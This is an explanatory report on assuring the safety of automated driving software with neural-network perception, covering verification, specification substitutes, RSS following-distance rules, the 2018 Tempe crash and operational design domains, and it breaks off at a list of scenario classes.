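# Assuring the safety of software that contains learned components and acts in an uncertain world

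## What safety assurance is and where uncertainty enters

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system's risk of causing harm is acceptably low. Engineers have long done this for aircraft controls, railway signals and car brakes, including the software inside them. It is harder when software must act in surroundings that nobody can list in advance, and harder still when parts of the software are learned from data rather than written by programmers. Automated driving has both difficulties, and regulators now want evidence that it is safe. Under UN regulations that UN News (2026) reported in June, a manufacturer must demonstrate that its automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system throughout the life cycle, and keep reporting how the vehicles perform on the road.

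*Safety Assurance under Uncertainties* (edited by Hasuo and Ishikawa, 2025) treats two difficulties as forms of uncertainty. The first is that developers do not know which conditions, objects and behaviour a system will meet in its environment. The second is that learned components, usually neural networks, are hard to explain, analyse or verify even in familiar surroundings. The publisher presents the book as the first comprehensive overview of techniques for specifying, modelling, testing and verifying software with these uncertainties.

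### Risk, and two ways of checking software

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, though engineers of automated systems usually narrow this to a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where tolerable risk is the level society accepts in the given context. Because a safe product still carries some risk, the guide recommends the name "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", which might suggest a guarantee of safety.

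Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, the statement of required behaviour. Validation checks whether a system that meets its specification also does what people need where they use it. A car can pass verification but fail validation, for example if its specification omits cyclists. The results of both go into a safety case, which *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes as a structured justification that the system is safe within a defined operational context.

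Testing, one of the two main ways to verify conventional software, runs the program on chosen inputs and compares each output with the correct one. A failed test proves that there is a fault, but passing proves only that the program was right on that input, under those conditions.

Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers give a verification tool a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property they want. The tool returns yes or no, and with a no it typically also returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) uses the notation E, M ⊨ P to mean that model M satisfies property P in environment E. Including E makes the assumptions about the environment explicit,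 which matters because the proof holds only where those assumptions do.

Within those limits, the method can be very strong. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. But *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science* (2017) notes that the big successes came with purely digital computation. Correctness is much harder to establish for systems that depend on training data or work in open environments.

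### Software that acts on the physical world

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on the physical world in a continuing loop. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) splits this loop into five functions: perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. An error in one function passes to the next.

Such systems have always contained uncertainty, and engineers have become good at bounding it. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) describes their methods. Analysts compute the longest time software can take to run. Designers duplicate or triplicate sensors and use voting to choose which reading to trust. For the Boeing 777's flight controls, they also used different processors, programming languages and compilers across the redundant copies, so that one mistake could not disable them all.

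According to Pinto, all this was workable because the controller shared the work with a human operator. A traditional controller has to handle a bounded range of physical values, such as speeds and temperatures, and a finite set of commands, while the operator judges what is going on outside. An autonomous system has to make that judgement itself, and its designers can no longer put firm bounds on either the environment or the goals.

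In an invented example, a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian standing in the road. Its camera takes ten pictures a second, and a neural network checks each one for pedestrians, starting when the car is 40 m from the pedestrian. The brakes take hold 0.5 s after the camera takes the picture in which the network recognises the pedestrian. The car then slows at 8 m/s² on a dry road or 5 m/s² on a wet one.

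During the delay the car covers v times the delay. Braking at a constant rate a, it needs v/a seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it covers a further v²/(2a). Together:

stopping distance = v × delay + v²/(2a)

- Dry road: 6.9 m + 12.1 m = 19.0 m
- Wet road: 6.9 m + 19.3 m = 26.2 m

On a wet road, then, a car 40 m from the pedestrian can travel 13.8 m before it is within its stopping distance. That takes about one second, or ten pictures, so the network can safely miss the pedestrian in one picture but not in ten in a row. The hazard is the state in which the car is closer to the pedestrian than its stopping distance and has not recognised them. Suppose such an emergency arises once in 100 hours of driving and society tolerates at most 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. The system may then fail in at most 10⁻⁸ × 100 = 10⁻⁶ of emergencies, or one in a million.

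### How a neural network comes about

A neural network is a long calculation that starts from numbers, here the brightness of each pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as setting negative sums to zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for "pedestrian". Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers but leave the values of the weights to be set later.

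The training program sets the weights, starting from random values. It runs the calculation on a picture that a person has labelled, measures how far the score is from the label, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over a very large number of pictures. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) calls this inductive development, from examples to behaviour, in contrast to the deductive route from requirements to code that safety engineers know.

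Anyone can print out a trained network's weights, but they don't help much in explaining why it failed. If a conventional program fails to brake, a programmer can look for and read the line that compares the distance with a threshold. In a network, the reason is spread over perhaps millions of multiplications, and typically no single one represents a leg, a coat or the edge of the road.

### Four assumptions of conventional assurance

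Conventional assurance depends on four assumptions that engineers rarely have to state: a specification exists, they can describe the environment, they can understand the program part by part, and they can predict its behaviour on untested inputs from its behaviour on tested ones.

A routine that sorts a list has an exact specification, but nobody has written one for "pedestrian". It would have to define, in terms of pixels, a category that includes a child in a costume and a man wheeling a bicycle but excludes a woman on a poster. *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning*, a talk summary from CPS-VO, an online hub for research on cyber-physical systems, uses the same example and gives the difficulty of specifying the concept as the reason machine learning is attractive for such a task.

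This gap affects car makers, whose established standard is ISO 26262. *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) summarises the standard's definition of functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. That covers a broken sensor or a coding mistake. But a network that overlooks a pedestrian may have run exactly as its makers built it, in which case the definition does not cover the failure.

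Kuwajima and colleagues propose using carefully chosen test data as the specification. In their example, 40% of the data comes from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights, and the network must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% by night. Engineers can check these figures, but the requirement is odd because a network that misses one pedestrian in ten can satisfy it. Showing that the system meets a target of one failure per million emergencies would take much more argument.

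What about the environment? A device driver, the program that operates a printer or a disk, meets the rest of the world through a well-defined interface. If engineers don't know what will come through it, they can allow for everything that might, and a bit more. Seshia and colleagues argue that this breaks down for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to name all the variables, and an environment model that permits any behaviour will produce so many spurious failures that the verification is useless. The braking example shows why. If the model lets a pedestrian step out from behind a van 15 m ahead, the answer is always no, because the car needs 19.0 m even on a dry road. No software could pass. Someone has to decide which behaviour to leave out, and the proof then depends on that decision. (Part of the decision is the operational domain, the stated conditions in which the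 makers intend the system to work.)

Engineers cope with large programs by establishing what each component guarantees and combining the guarantees. When a program contains a neural network, they can do this around the network but hardly inside it, because no layer has its own specification. Retraining makes verification harder still. Seshia and colleagues point out that a system that keeps learning also keeps changing, so its verifiers must either allow for future changes or repeat the verification as changes happen.

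The assumption about untested inputs was never quite secure, because no finite set of examples formally justifies a general claim, as the CPS-VO summary observes. Testers of ordinary code still have a good informal reason to extrapolate. They can see that the same few lines handle every speed from 0 to 50 km/h, so a test at 30 is some evidence of how the code behaves at 31. That reason is much weaker for neural networks. Both Seshia and colleagues and Kuwajima and colleagues cite adversarial examples, in which a change to a picture too slight for a person to notice causes a network to label it wrongly, sometimes with high confidence.

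Uncertainty also enters for a statistical reason. Learning theory can show that a network's error is probably below some bound, but such results usually assume that every example comes independently from one unchanging source, a setting that *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* calls somewhat unrealistic. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) concludes that assuring learned systems, unlike assuring traditional software, will require arguments about the remaining failure rate.

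Others have drawn up lists that can be compared with these four. Seshia and colleagues name five challenges for verified AI, their term for AI systems with "strong, ideally provable" assurances of correctness. Kuwajima and colleagues name four things that learned models lack.

| Assumption | What weakens it | Nearest challenge in Seshia and colleagues | Nearest lack in Kuwajima and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
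| A specification exists | No exact definition of "pedestrian" | Formal specification | Requirements specification |
| Engineers can describe the environment | Traffic has variables that nobody has listed | Environment modelling | Requirements specification |
| Engineers can understand the program part by part | Weights do not correspond to rules | Modelling systems that learn | Design specification, interpretability |
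| Tested inputs tell about untested ones | Imperceptible changes can alter the label | Engines for training, testing and verification (in part) | Robustness |

The match is close for the first three rows and loose for the last. The challenge about engines is mostly about computing and would remain even if networks generalised perfectly. Proof tools have to become fast enough for large networks and traffic full of other agents, and they have to return quantities as well as yes-or-no answers. The fifth challenge, designing systems to be correct by construction, has no row because it is a goal for the design process and conventional engineers did not assume it either. The Berkeley group's website, BerkeleyLearnVerify, lists later work under each heading, including Scenic, a language for describing scenes and scenarios, VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, and industrial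 case studies on automated cars and on a neural network that taxis aircraft.

### Variability, ignorance and shift

Uncertainty about the environment comes in two kinds, which call for different treatment. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the world, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data or study could reduce it.

In the braking example, the uncertainty about whether it will be raining at the next emergency is aleatoric. Engineers can estimate how often it rains and design for the wet stopping distance, but they cannot predict the weather at the next emergency, however much they study it. They can, however, test the figure of 5 m/s² for wet braking. If an engineer suspects that worn tyres allow only 4 m/s², the stopping distance might be 31 m instead of 26.2 m, and an afternoon on a wet test track would greatly reduce that uncertainty.

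Khan and colleagues note that uncertainty about weather and traffic is aleatoric to the extent that conditions vary, and epistemic to the extent that developers have modelled or tested them badly. The distinction also affects which mathematics to use. Ordinary probability theory can describe sensor noise with a known distribution. Where engineers don't know the distribution, Pinto suggests that other frameworks may suit better, such as Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an analyst assign belief to "wet or dry, unknown which" without splitting it between the two.

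Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it encounters in use. Kuwajima and colleagues trace much of the problem to the common practice of dividing one collection of data into a training part and a test part. The two parts then resemble each other, and the test result looks good, but no one knows how well either represents actual road conditions. Those conditions also change over time. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a network trained on pictures taken in clear weather may behave unexpectedly in fog.

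Suppose a network misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear air and 10% in fog. On a test set with 1% fog images, it misses about 0.2% overall. In a month when 30% of encounters happen in fog, it misses about 3.1%, roughly fifteen times as many, even though the network has not changed. It would be worse if the test set contained no fog, because engineers would not know the miss rate in fog at all. To notice a shift, engineers must compare the data from the road with a description of the test data, which is why Kuwajima and colleagues count the missing requirements specification as a barrier here too.

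### What 186 studies report

The November 2026 survey by Khan and colleagues gives an idea of where researchers have focused. Their search of three databases returned 2,960 records. A script discarded most of these because they fell outside a chosen list of journals and conferences or the years 2015 to 2026. The team screened the remaining 410 by title and abstract, read 243 in full and kept 163. Following citations in both directions added 23 more. The team sorted the studies into 16 kinds of uncertainty, and one study could count under several.

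The most common kind was safety and specification uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a system meets its safety requirements when the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous. It was addressed in 89 of the 186 studies (47.8%). Environmental uncertainty and model uncertainty (incomplete knowledge of the system itself) were each addressed in 53 studies (28.5%), and randomness and uncertain physical dynamics in 48 each (25.8%). Only 24 studies (12.9%) covered uncertain data, which includes distribution shift, and 12 (6.5%) covered uncertainty about which scenarios to test.

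The top category is perhaps better read as a consequence than a cause. When the team coded the sources of uncertainty, they assigned only 30 studies to requirements, specification and testing, and 108 to the environment and physical processes. They could determine when the uncertainty occurred in 185 studies. It occurred in operation in 91 of these, in development and testing in 35, and in both in 59.

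The remedies, again with overlaps, came out as follows. The list leaves out some smaller or less distinct groups.

| Remedy | Studies | Share of 186 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and resource management | 72 | 38.7% |
| Simulation, digital twins and run-time models | 58 | 31.2% |
| Security, privacy and resilience to attack | 43 | 23.1% |
| Probabilistic and Bayesian modelling | 40 | 21.5% |
| Robust and adaptive control | 37 | 19.9% |
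| Run-time monitoring and detection | 37 | 19.9% |
| Scenario-based testing and falsification | 35 | 18.8% |
| Formal verification and logic-based assurance | 34 | 18.3% |
| State estimation | 26 | 14.0% |
| Fault tolerance and fallback architectures | 10 | 5.4% |

A digital twin is a simulated copy that engineers keep synchronized with a real device. Falsification is an automated search for a scenario that violates the specification.

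These shares measure research attention in the venues the survey covered. One journal, *IEEE Transactions on Industrial Informatics*, supplied 72 of the 186 studies, and the list of venues left out the main machine-learning and robotics conferences, where much of the work on learned perception appears. That may partly explain the low figure for uncertain data. The ranking of remedies is also uncertain. The survey's abstract names run-time monitoring, robust and adaptive control, and probabilistic reasoning as the primary ones, but optimisation, simulation and security all have higher counts than any of these three. The "optimisation" category is also broad. It includes a method for choosing which driving scenarios to test first, from a study that is also listed under scenario-based testing.

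## Deciding what counts as safe and writing it so that it can be checked

The most common uncertainty in the studies that Khan and colleagues surveyed was whether a system meets its safety requirements. To write those requirements, engineers normally start with the whole vehicle. They list its hazards, set a tolerable rate for each, work out what the vehicle must do to stay within those rates, and then decide what the neural network must do.

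### From a hazard to a number

Hazard analysis starts with the functions of the system. For each one, analysts ask what would happen if the system failed to perform it, performed it too late, or performed it at the wrong moment. With emergency braking, for example, the car might not brake for a pedestrian, might brake too late, or might brake hard for no reason with a lorry close behind. Checklists help analysts think of hazards they would otherwise forget. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) used a computer vision checklist called CV-HAZOP. Its 1,470 entries cover what can go wrong with the light source, the medium the light crosses, the object, the camera and the algorithm.

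Many hazards can arise even when no part is broken. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* lists nine sources of hazard, including sensor limitations, machine-learning errors and inadequate driving behaviour as well as mechanical, electrical and software faults.

What rate of harm is tolerable is a social question more than an engineering one. Czarnecki's list of influences on the answer includes the benefit of the risky function, the cost of reducing the risk, who controls the risk and public opinion. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving. Human driving causes about one death per million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour), and they assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, a judgement they based loosely on airbags and aviation.

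The braking example tolerates 10⁻⁸ collisions with pedestrians per hour, which would use up the 10⁻⁹ target if one collision in ten were fatal. The resulting allowance of 10⁻⁶ missed stops per emergency depends on the emergency rate as much as on the tolerance. If the same car drove around schools and faced one emergency an hour, it could fail to stop in only 10⁻⁸ of them.

The allowance also has to cover everything from the lens to the tyres. If engineers set aside a tenth of it for failures of the brakes and computers, 9 × 10⁻⁷ remains for recognising the pedestrian. The miss rate this permits per picture depends on whether misses tend to occur together. On a wet road the network has ten pictures to work with. If its misses were independent, it could miss the pedestrian in nearly one picture in four, because 0.25¹⁰ is about 10⁻⁶. But if whatever hides the pedestrian in one picture hides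 them in all ten, the miss rate per picture can be no more than about one in a million.

Avoiding needless braking places an opposing demand on the network. At ten pictures a second, it examines 36,000 pictures an hour. Suppose engineers tolerate one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours, and that one false detection triggers a stop. The network must then raise false alarms in fewer than three pictures per billion. Engineers could relax this limit by making the car wait for detections in several pictures, but each extra picture delays braking by 0.1 s, during which the car travels 1.4 m.

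### A safe following distance

Requirements for the whole car are often easier to formalise than requirements for the network, because they concern positions, speeds and braking rates. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) explains that an RSS rule pairs a condition with a "proper response", a manoeuvre that avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition still holds. The condition depends on present positions and speeds, so the car can check it without predicting what will happen next.

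Two cars travel in one lane, the rear car at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule assumes it can achieve. The rear car, at worst, accelerates at a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking the rule allows it.

- While reacting, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
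- While braking, it covers a further (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min).
- The front car covers v_f² / (2b_max) before it stops.

The gap at the start must exceed the difference:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

If this comes out negative, the safe distance is zero. For two cars at 13.9 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

d = 6.95 + 0.38 + 29.65 − 12.08 ≈ 24.9 m

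That is a gap of about 1.8 seconds.

The formula compares only where the cars come to rest, but it also rules out an earlier collision. The front car brakes harder than the rear one, so once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. Before their speeds are equal, the gap can only grow. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and the rule covers both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole journey by induction. The rear car starts from a safe gap. Whenever the gap is about to become unsafe, the car responds properly until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, so each stretch of driving ends without a collision and the next begins safely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification, states the safe distances as theorems, both for cars travelling in the same direction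 and for cars meeting head-on. For two cars meeting head-on, each travelling at 13.9 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², the safe distance is about 74 m.

The proof depends on its parameter values. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers could allow for any braking rate by setting b_max to infinity, which treats every car ahead as already stationary. The gap in the example then grows to 37.0 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. With a set of sample values that Hasuo quotes (ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s² and the same braking rates), the gap is only 18.5 m. The designers of RSS want regulators to choose the values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

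RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars around it steer into it. The formulas are intended to express five common-sense rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

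### Reaching the goal as well

A car that only avoids collisions may never get where it needs to go. Suppose it develops a fault and must stop at a given point on the hard shoulder, two lanes away. It could keep every safe distance and still drive past that point because no gap opened in time. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses this pull-over scenario and notes that the original RSS rules are necessary but not sufficient for it.

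*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022) introduced goal-aware RSS, which adds the goal to the rule. The method comes from Floyd-Hoare logic, which proves programs correct by stating what must be true before and after each step. Engineers split the manoeuvre into stages and work backwards. They first find the speed and position the car needs on the shoulder to stop at the target. That condition becomes the goal of the preceding lane change. They then find the condition the lane change must start from, and continue back to the present moment. If the car meets the resulting condition now, the planned sequence will bring it to the target without a collision.

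The rule for pulling over also guarantees that the car reaches its target, but it needs a stronger assumption, that the other cars keep a constant speed. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) handles cars that change speed by switching to the original collision-avoiding rule and giving up the guarantee of reaching the target.

### Scoring a near miss

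Engineers also want to know how close a car came to breaking a rule. Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about quantities that change over time. It joins comparisons, such as "the distance is more than 5 m", with words such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually", and it can limit "always" and "eventually" to a time window. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives the example of an emergency braking system that must always keep the car more than 5 m from an obstacle.

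Besides true or false, the logic gives each run of the system a number, called its robustness. For a simple comparison this is the margin, here the distance minus 5 m. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "not" reverses the sign, "always" takes the smallest margin over the period and "eventually" the largest. A positive result means that the car kept the rule, and a negative one that it broke it. Applied to the braking example on a wet road, where the car needs 26.2 m to stop, the 5 m rule gives:

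| Distance to pedestrian at recognition | Smallest distance reached | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 13.8 m | +8.8 |
| 35 m | 8.8 m | +3.8 |
| 30 m | 3.8 m | −1.2 |
| 25 m | 0 m (collision) | −5.0 |
| 10 m | 0 m (collision) | −5.0 |

A search program can use these numbers to detect whether it is getting closer to a failure, which it could not do with only a pass or fail result. But the score measures only the quantities in the rule. The car in the last row hits the pedestrian at about 46 km/h and the car in the row above at about 13 km/h, yet both score −5.0. Engineers who care about the difference have to add impact speed to the rule and decide how many metres of distance should count the same as one metre per second of speed.

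### Four substitutes for a definition of "pedestrian"

All these rules take the positions of other road users as given. In the car, those positions come partly from a neural network, and there is no equally exact rule for what the network should count as a pedestrian. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) attribute this difficulty to the concept itself, which is socially constructed and which people define differently. Engineers also couldn't define it by listing every picture that contains a pedestrian. Dreossi and colleagues point out that a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million forms. Engineers use four substitutes for an exact definition, often in combination.

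The most common way to specify what a learned component should do is with labelled data. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, quote the slogan "data is the new specification". The people who label the pictures therefore decide what counts as a pedestrian, and they disagree, for instance about whether someone is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Czarnecki says it may take as many as six independent votes to settle a label. The data also sets no requirements for situations it doesn't include. Bensalem and colleagues show that the error rate, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use, equals the "probability of failure on demand" that safety engineers already work with. In the braking example, however, the demand is a whole emergency, and a data set of separate pictures does not show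 how misses cluster within an emergency.

A different approach takes human eyesight as the standard. If a change to a picture would not stop a person recognising the object, it should not stop the network either. In a 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues added random noise to a street scene and used a formula for human vision to calculate how much noise would remain invisible. The limit was a variance of 0.067, but at only 0.001 the object detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the original.

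The 2022 study extended this to visible changes. Hu and colleagues chose eight image changes, including frost, blur and brightness, that correspond to hazards in CV-HAZOP. About 2,000 people then tried to recognise cars in the altered pictures. The results gave a limit of 0.84 for frost, on a scale where 0 means no visible degradation and values near 1 mean severe degradation. Frost up to that limit should not reduce a network's accuracy. A separate requirement, with a limit of 0.91, is that the network should keep giving the same labels. Because those labels need not be correct, engineers can check this requirement on unlabelled pictures. The researchers tested 13 image classifiers and found reliability gaps that existing methods had missed.

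These requirements are precise and a computer can check them, but they only compare a network's performance on altered pictures with its performance on clear ones. A network that misses 10% of pedestrians in clear pictures passes if it also misses 10% in frosty ones. The method also works only for changes to a picture that a formula can produce. The 2020 paper leaves open how to write requirements for a pedestrian who changes clothes, or for shadows that cover part of an object.

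Partial properties are statements that must hold whatever the full definition turns out to be. For example, if the picture shifts to the left, the box around a pedestrian should shift by the same amount, and a person's detected position should not jump 10 m between two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart. Czarnecki recommends using such properties to generate tests and to monitor the system during operation. They take little effort to check because many need no labels. They can reveal inconsistent outputs, but a network that never reports a pedestrian would satisfy both examples.

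Finally, engineers can derive a bound from what the car needs. Czarnecki's sample requirement is that, within the operational domain, the car detects pedestrians on the road up to 10 m away within 0.5 s, with a probability of missing them of at most 10⁻⁹ and a position error of at most 0.5 m. That range would suit a car travelling at about 32 km/h, given the dry-road figures in the braking example. At 50 km/h on a wet road, the car would need a range of at least 26.7 m, which is the stopping distance plus the position error. Bounds like these can serve as perception contracts, which engineers can rely on in a proof about the rest of the car.

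Dreossi and colleagues also start from the car's needs, but they use them to find where the network's errors matter. They simulate the car once with a perfect classifier and once with one that is always wrong. Where both runs end the same way, the network makes no difference. In the braking example, if a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of the car and stays there, the car hits them either way. The situations to examine are those where the two runs end differently.

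This last substitute is the only one that connects the network to the tolerable rate of harm, and it should probably come first. But it supplies numbers without defining what they count. To count missed pedestrians, someone still has to decide which objects were pedestrians, and that again requires labels.

### The requirements behind the 2018 Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away and travelling at 71 km/h. Even within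 Uber's limits on its braking, the car could have stopped in about 41 m.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
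| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. The wrong labels alone need not have been fatal, since a car should also avoid hitting a bicycle. But the system discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and it did not treat pedestrians away from a crosswalk as intending to cross. The company knew that people crossed there, but the software's requirements did not account for it. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed mid-block, and operator training covered the hazard.

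The emergency requirements made matters worse. Uber was worried about false alarms, so when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within those limits, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

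In Tempe, the second began 1.2 s before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But under the 5 m/s³ limit, braking takes 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left, so the car would still have been travelling at about 56 km/h. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

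The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and named Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed what the system was supposed to do. The software now had to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and brake in an emergency without the delay, even if braking could only reduce the impact. Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could change to 20 m/s³ and left Volvo's system on.

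### When the formal rule is the wrong rule

The software in Tempe largely did what its designers had specified, which illustrates the main objection to formal rules. A proof that a car obeys a rule does little to show that the car is safe if the rule captures the wrong idea of safety, and the proof may make people trust the car too much.

RSS is open to this charge because it is about responsibility. Hasuo states that a vehicle that follows the RSS principles is not responsible for an accident. This is useful to a manufacturer worried about liability, but pedestrians care about whether they are hit. Czarnecki uses a collision between a GM Cruise car and a motorcycle to contrast blame with injury risk. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) object in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that physics-based measures such as RSS ignore how road users react to one another. For example,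 a human driver slows down on seeing a child look towards a ball in the road, before any safe distance is at risk of being breached.

Defenders of RSS can answer part of this criticism by pointing to its fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid a crash if it safely can, whoever is at fault. The broader reply is that people discover that a rule is wrong by writing it formally. Eberhart and colleagues argue that a mathematical proof makes every assumption explicit, so outsiders can examine and dispute it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates the RSS rules into a logic of obligations to expose ambiguities and derive consequences that would otherwise go unnoticed.

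The reply is convincing for assumptions that somebody has written down. It is much less convincing for a hazard that nobody has thought of, because a proof can be complete without covering that hazard. The Tempe crash seems to be the first kind of case. The assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks is easy to write down, and Uber's own test drivers could have said that it was false.

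## Describing the world the system will meet

Uber's engineers had not accounted for people who cross the road mid-block. To avoid such omissions, makers of automated vehicles specify where and when a vehicle may drive, identify what it could encounter there, and model those situations for tests and proofs.

### Writing an operational domain

ISO 34503, the international standard for describing operational domains, has three top-level headings, which *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) lists as scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. For the car in the braking example, a first version might read:

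- Scenery: mapped city streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h and no roadworks
- Environmental conditions: daylight, visibility of at least 100 m, a dry or wet road without standing water, snow or ice
- Dynamic elements: cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, but no police officers directing traffic

The standard distinguishes the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the vehicle is designed to operate in, from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions it will actually meet where its operator wants to use it. If the city has fog on twenty days a year and the design domain excludes fog, the operator must suspend the service on those days or the engineers must extend the design domain.

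Somebody has to be able to check every entry in the description. "Good weather" is too vague to check. "A road that allows braking at 5 m/s²" is precise, but the car can measure this only by braking, so engineers need a substitute, such as readings from a rain sensor and a thermometer. A formal language helps with writing the description. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) uses Pkl, a configuration language in which engineers can attach a permitted range to each value. Engineers must then check that their tests cover the domain, and the car or its operator must check during every trip that the car is still inside it.

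*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead derives the conditions from data. This should keep the domain close to the evidence, but it also carries over any gaps. For example, if nobody recorded hail, the data gives no basis for driving in it.

### From a domain to scenarios

A scenario describes a road, its conditions, the people and vehicles on it, and what they do over time. Engineers write scenarios by hand, generate them by varying parameters, or reconstruct them from driving logs and crash reports (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*).

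An engineer might derive scenarios from the domain above by combining one entry from each heading, such as a wet street, low sun and a pedestrian crossing from the right. The engineer would then list the quantities that can vary, including walking speed, road grip and the position of parked cars, and give each a range. Choosing one value from every range produces a scenario that a simulator can run. The number of scenarios grows quickly with the number of quantities. Eight quantities with ten values each give 100 million scenarios, and a single simulator would need about 32 years to run them at ten seconds each.

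ISO 21448, a car safety standard, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It expects developers to start with at least a rudimentary operational domain and performance targets for sensors and other parts, as *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) notes. The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for a situation that exposes a weakness in the system, and it separates known triggering conditions from unknown ones. Engineers accordingly sort scenarios into four classes:

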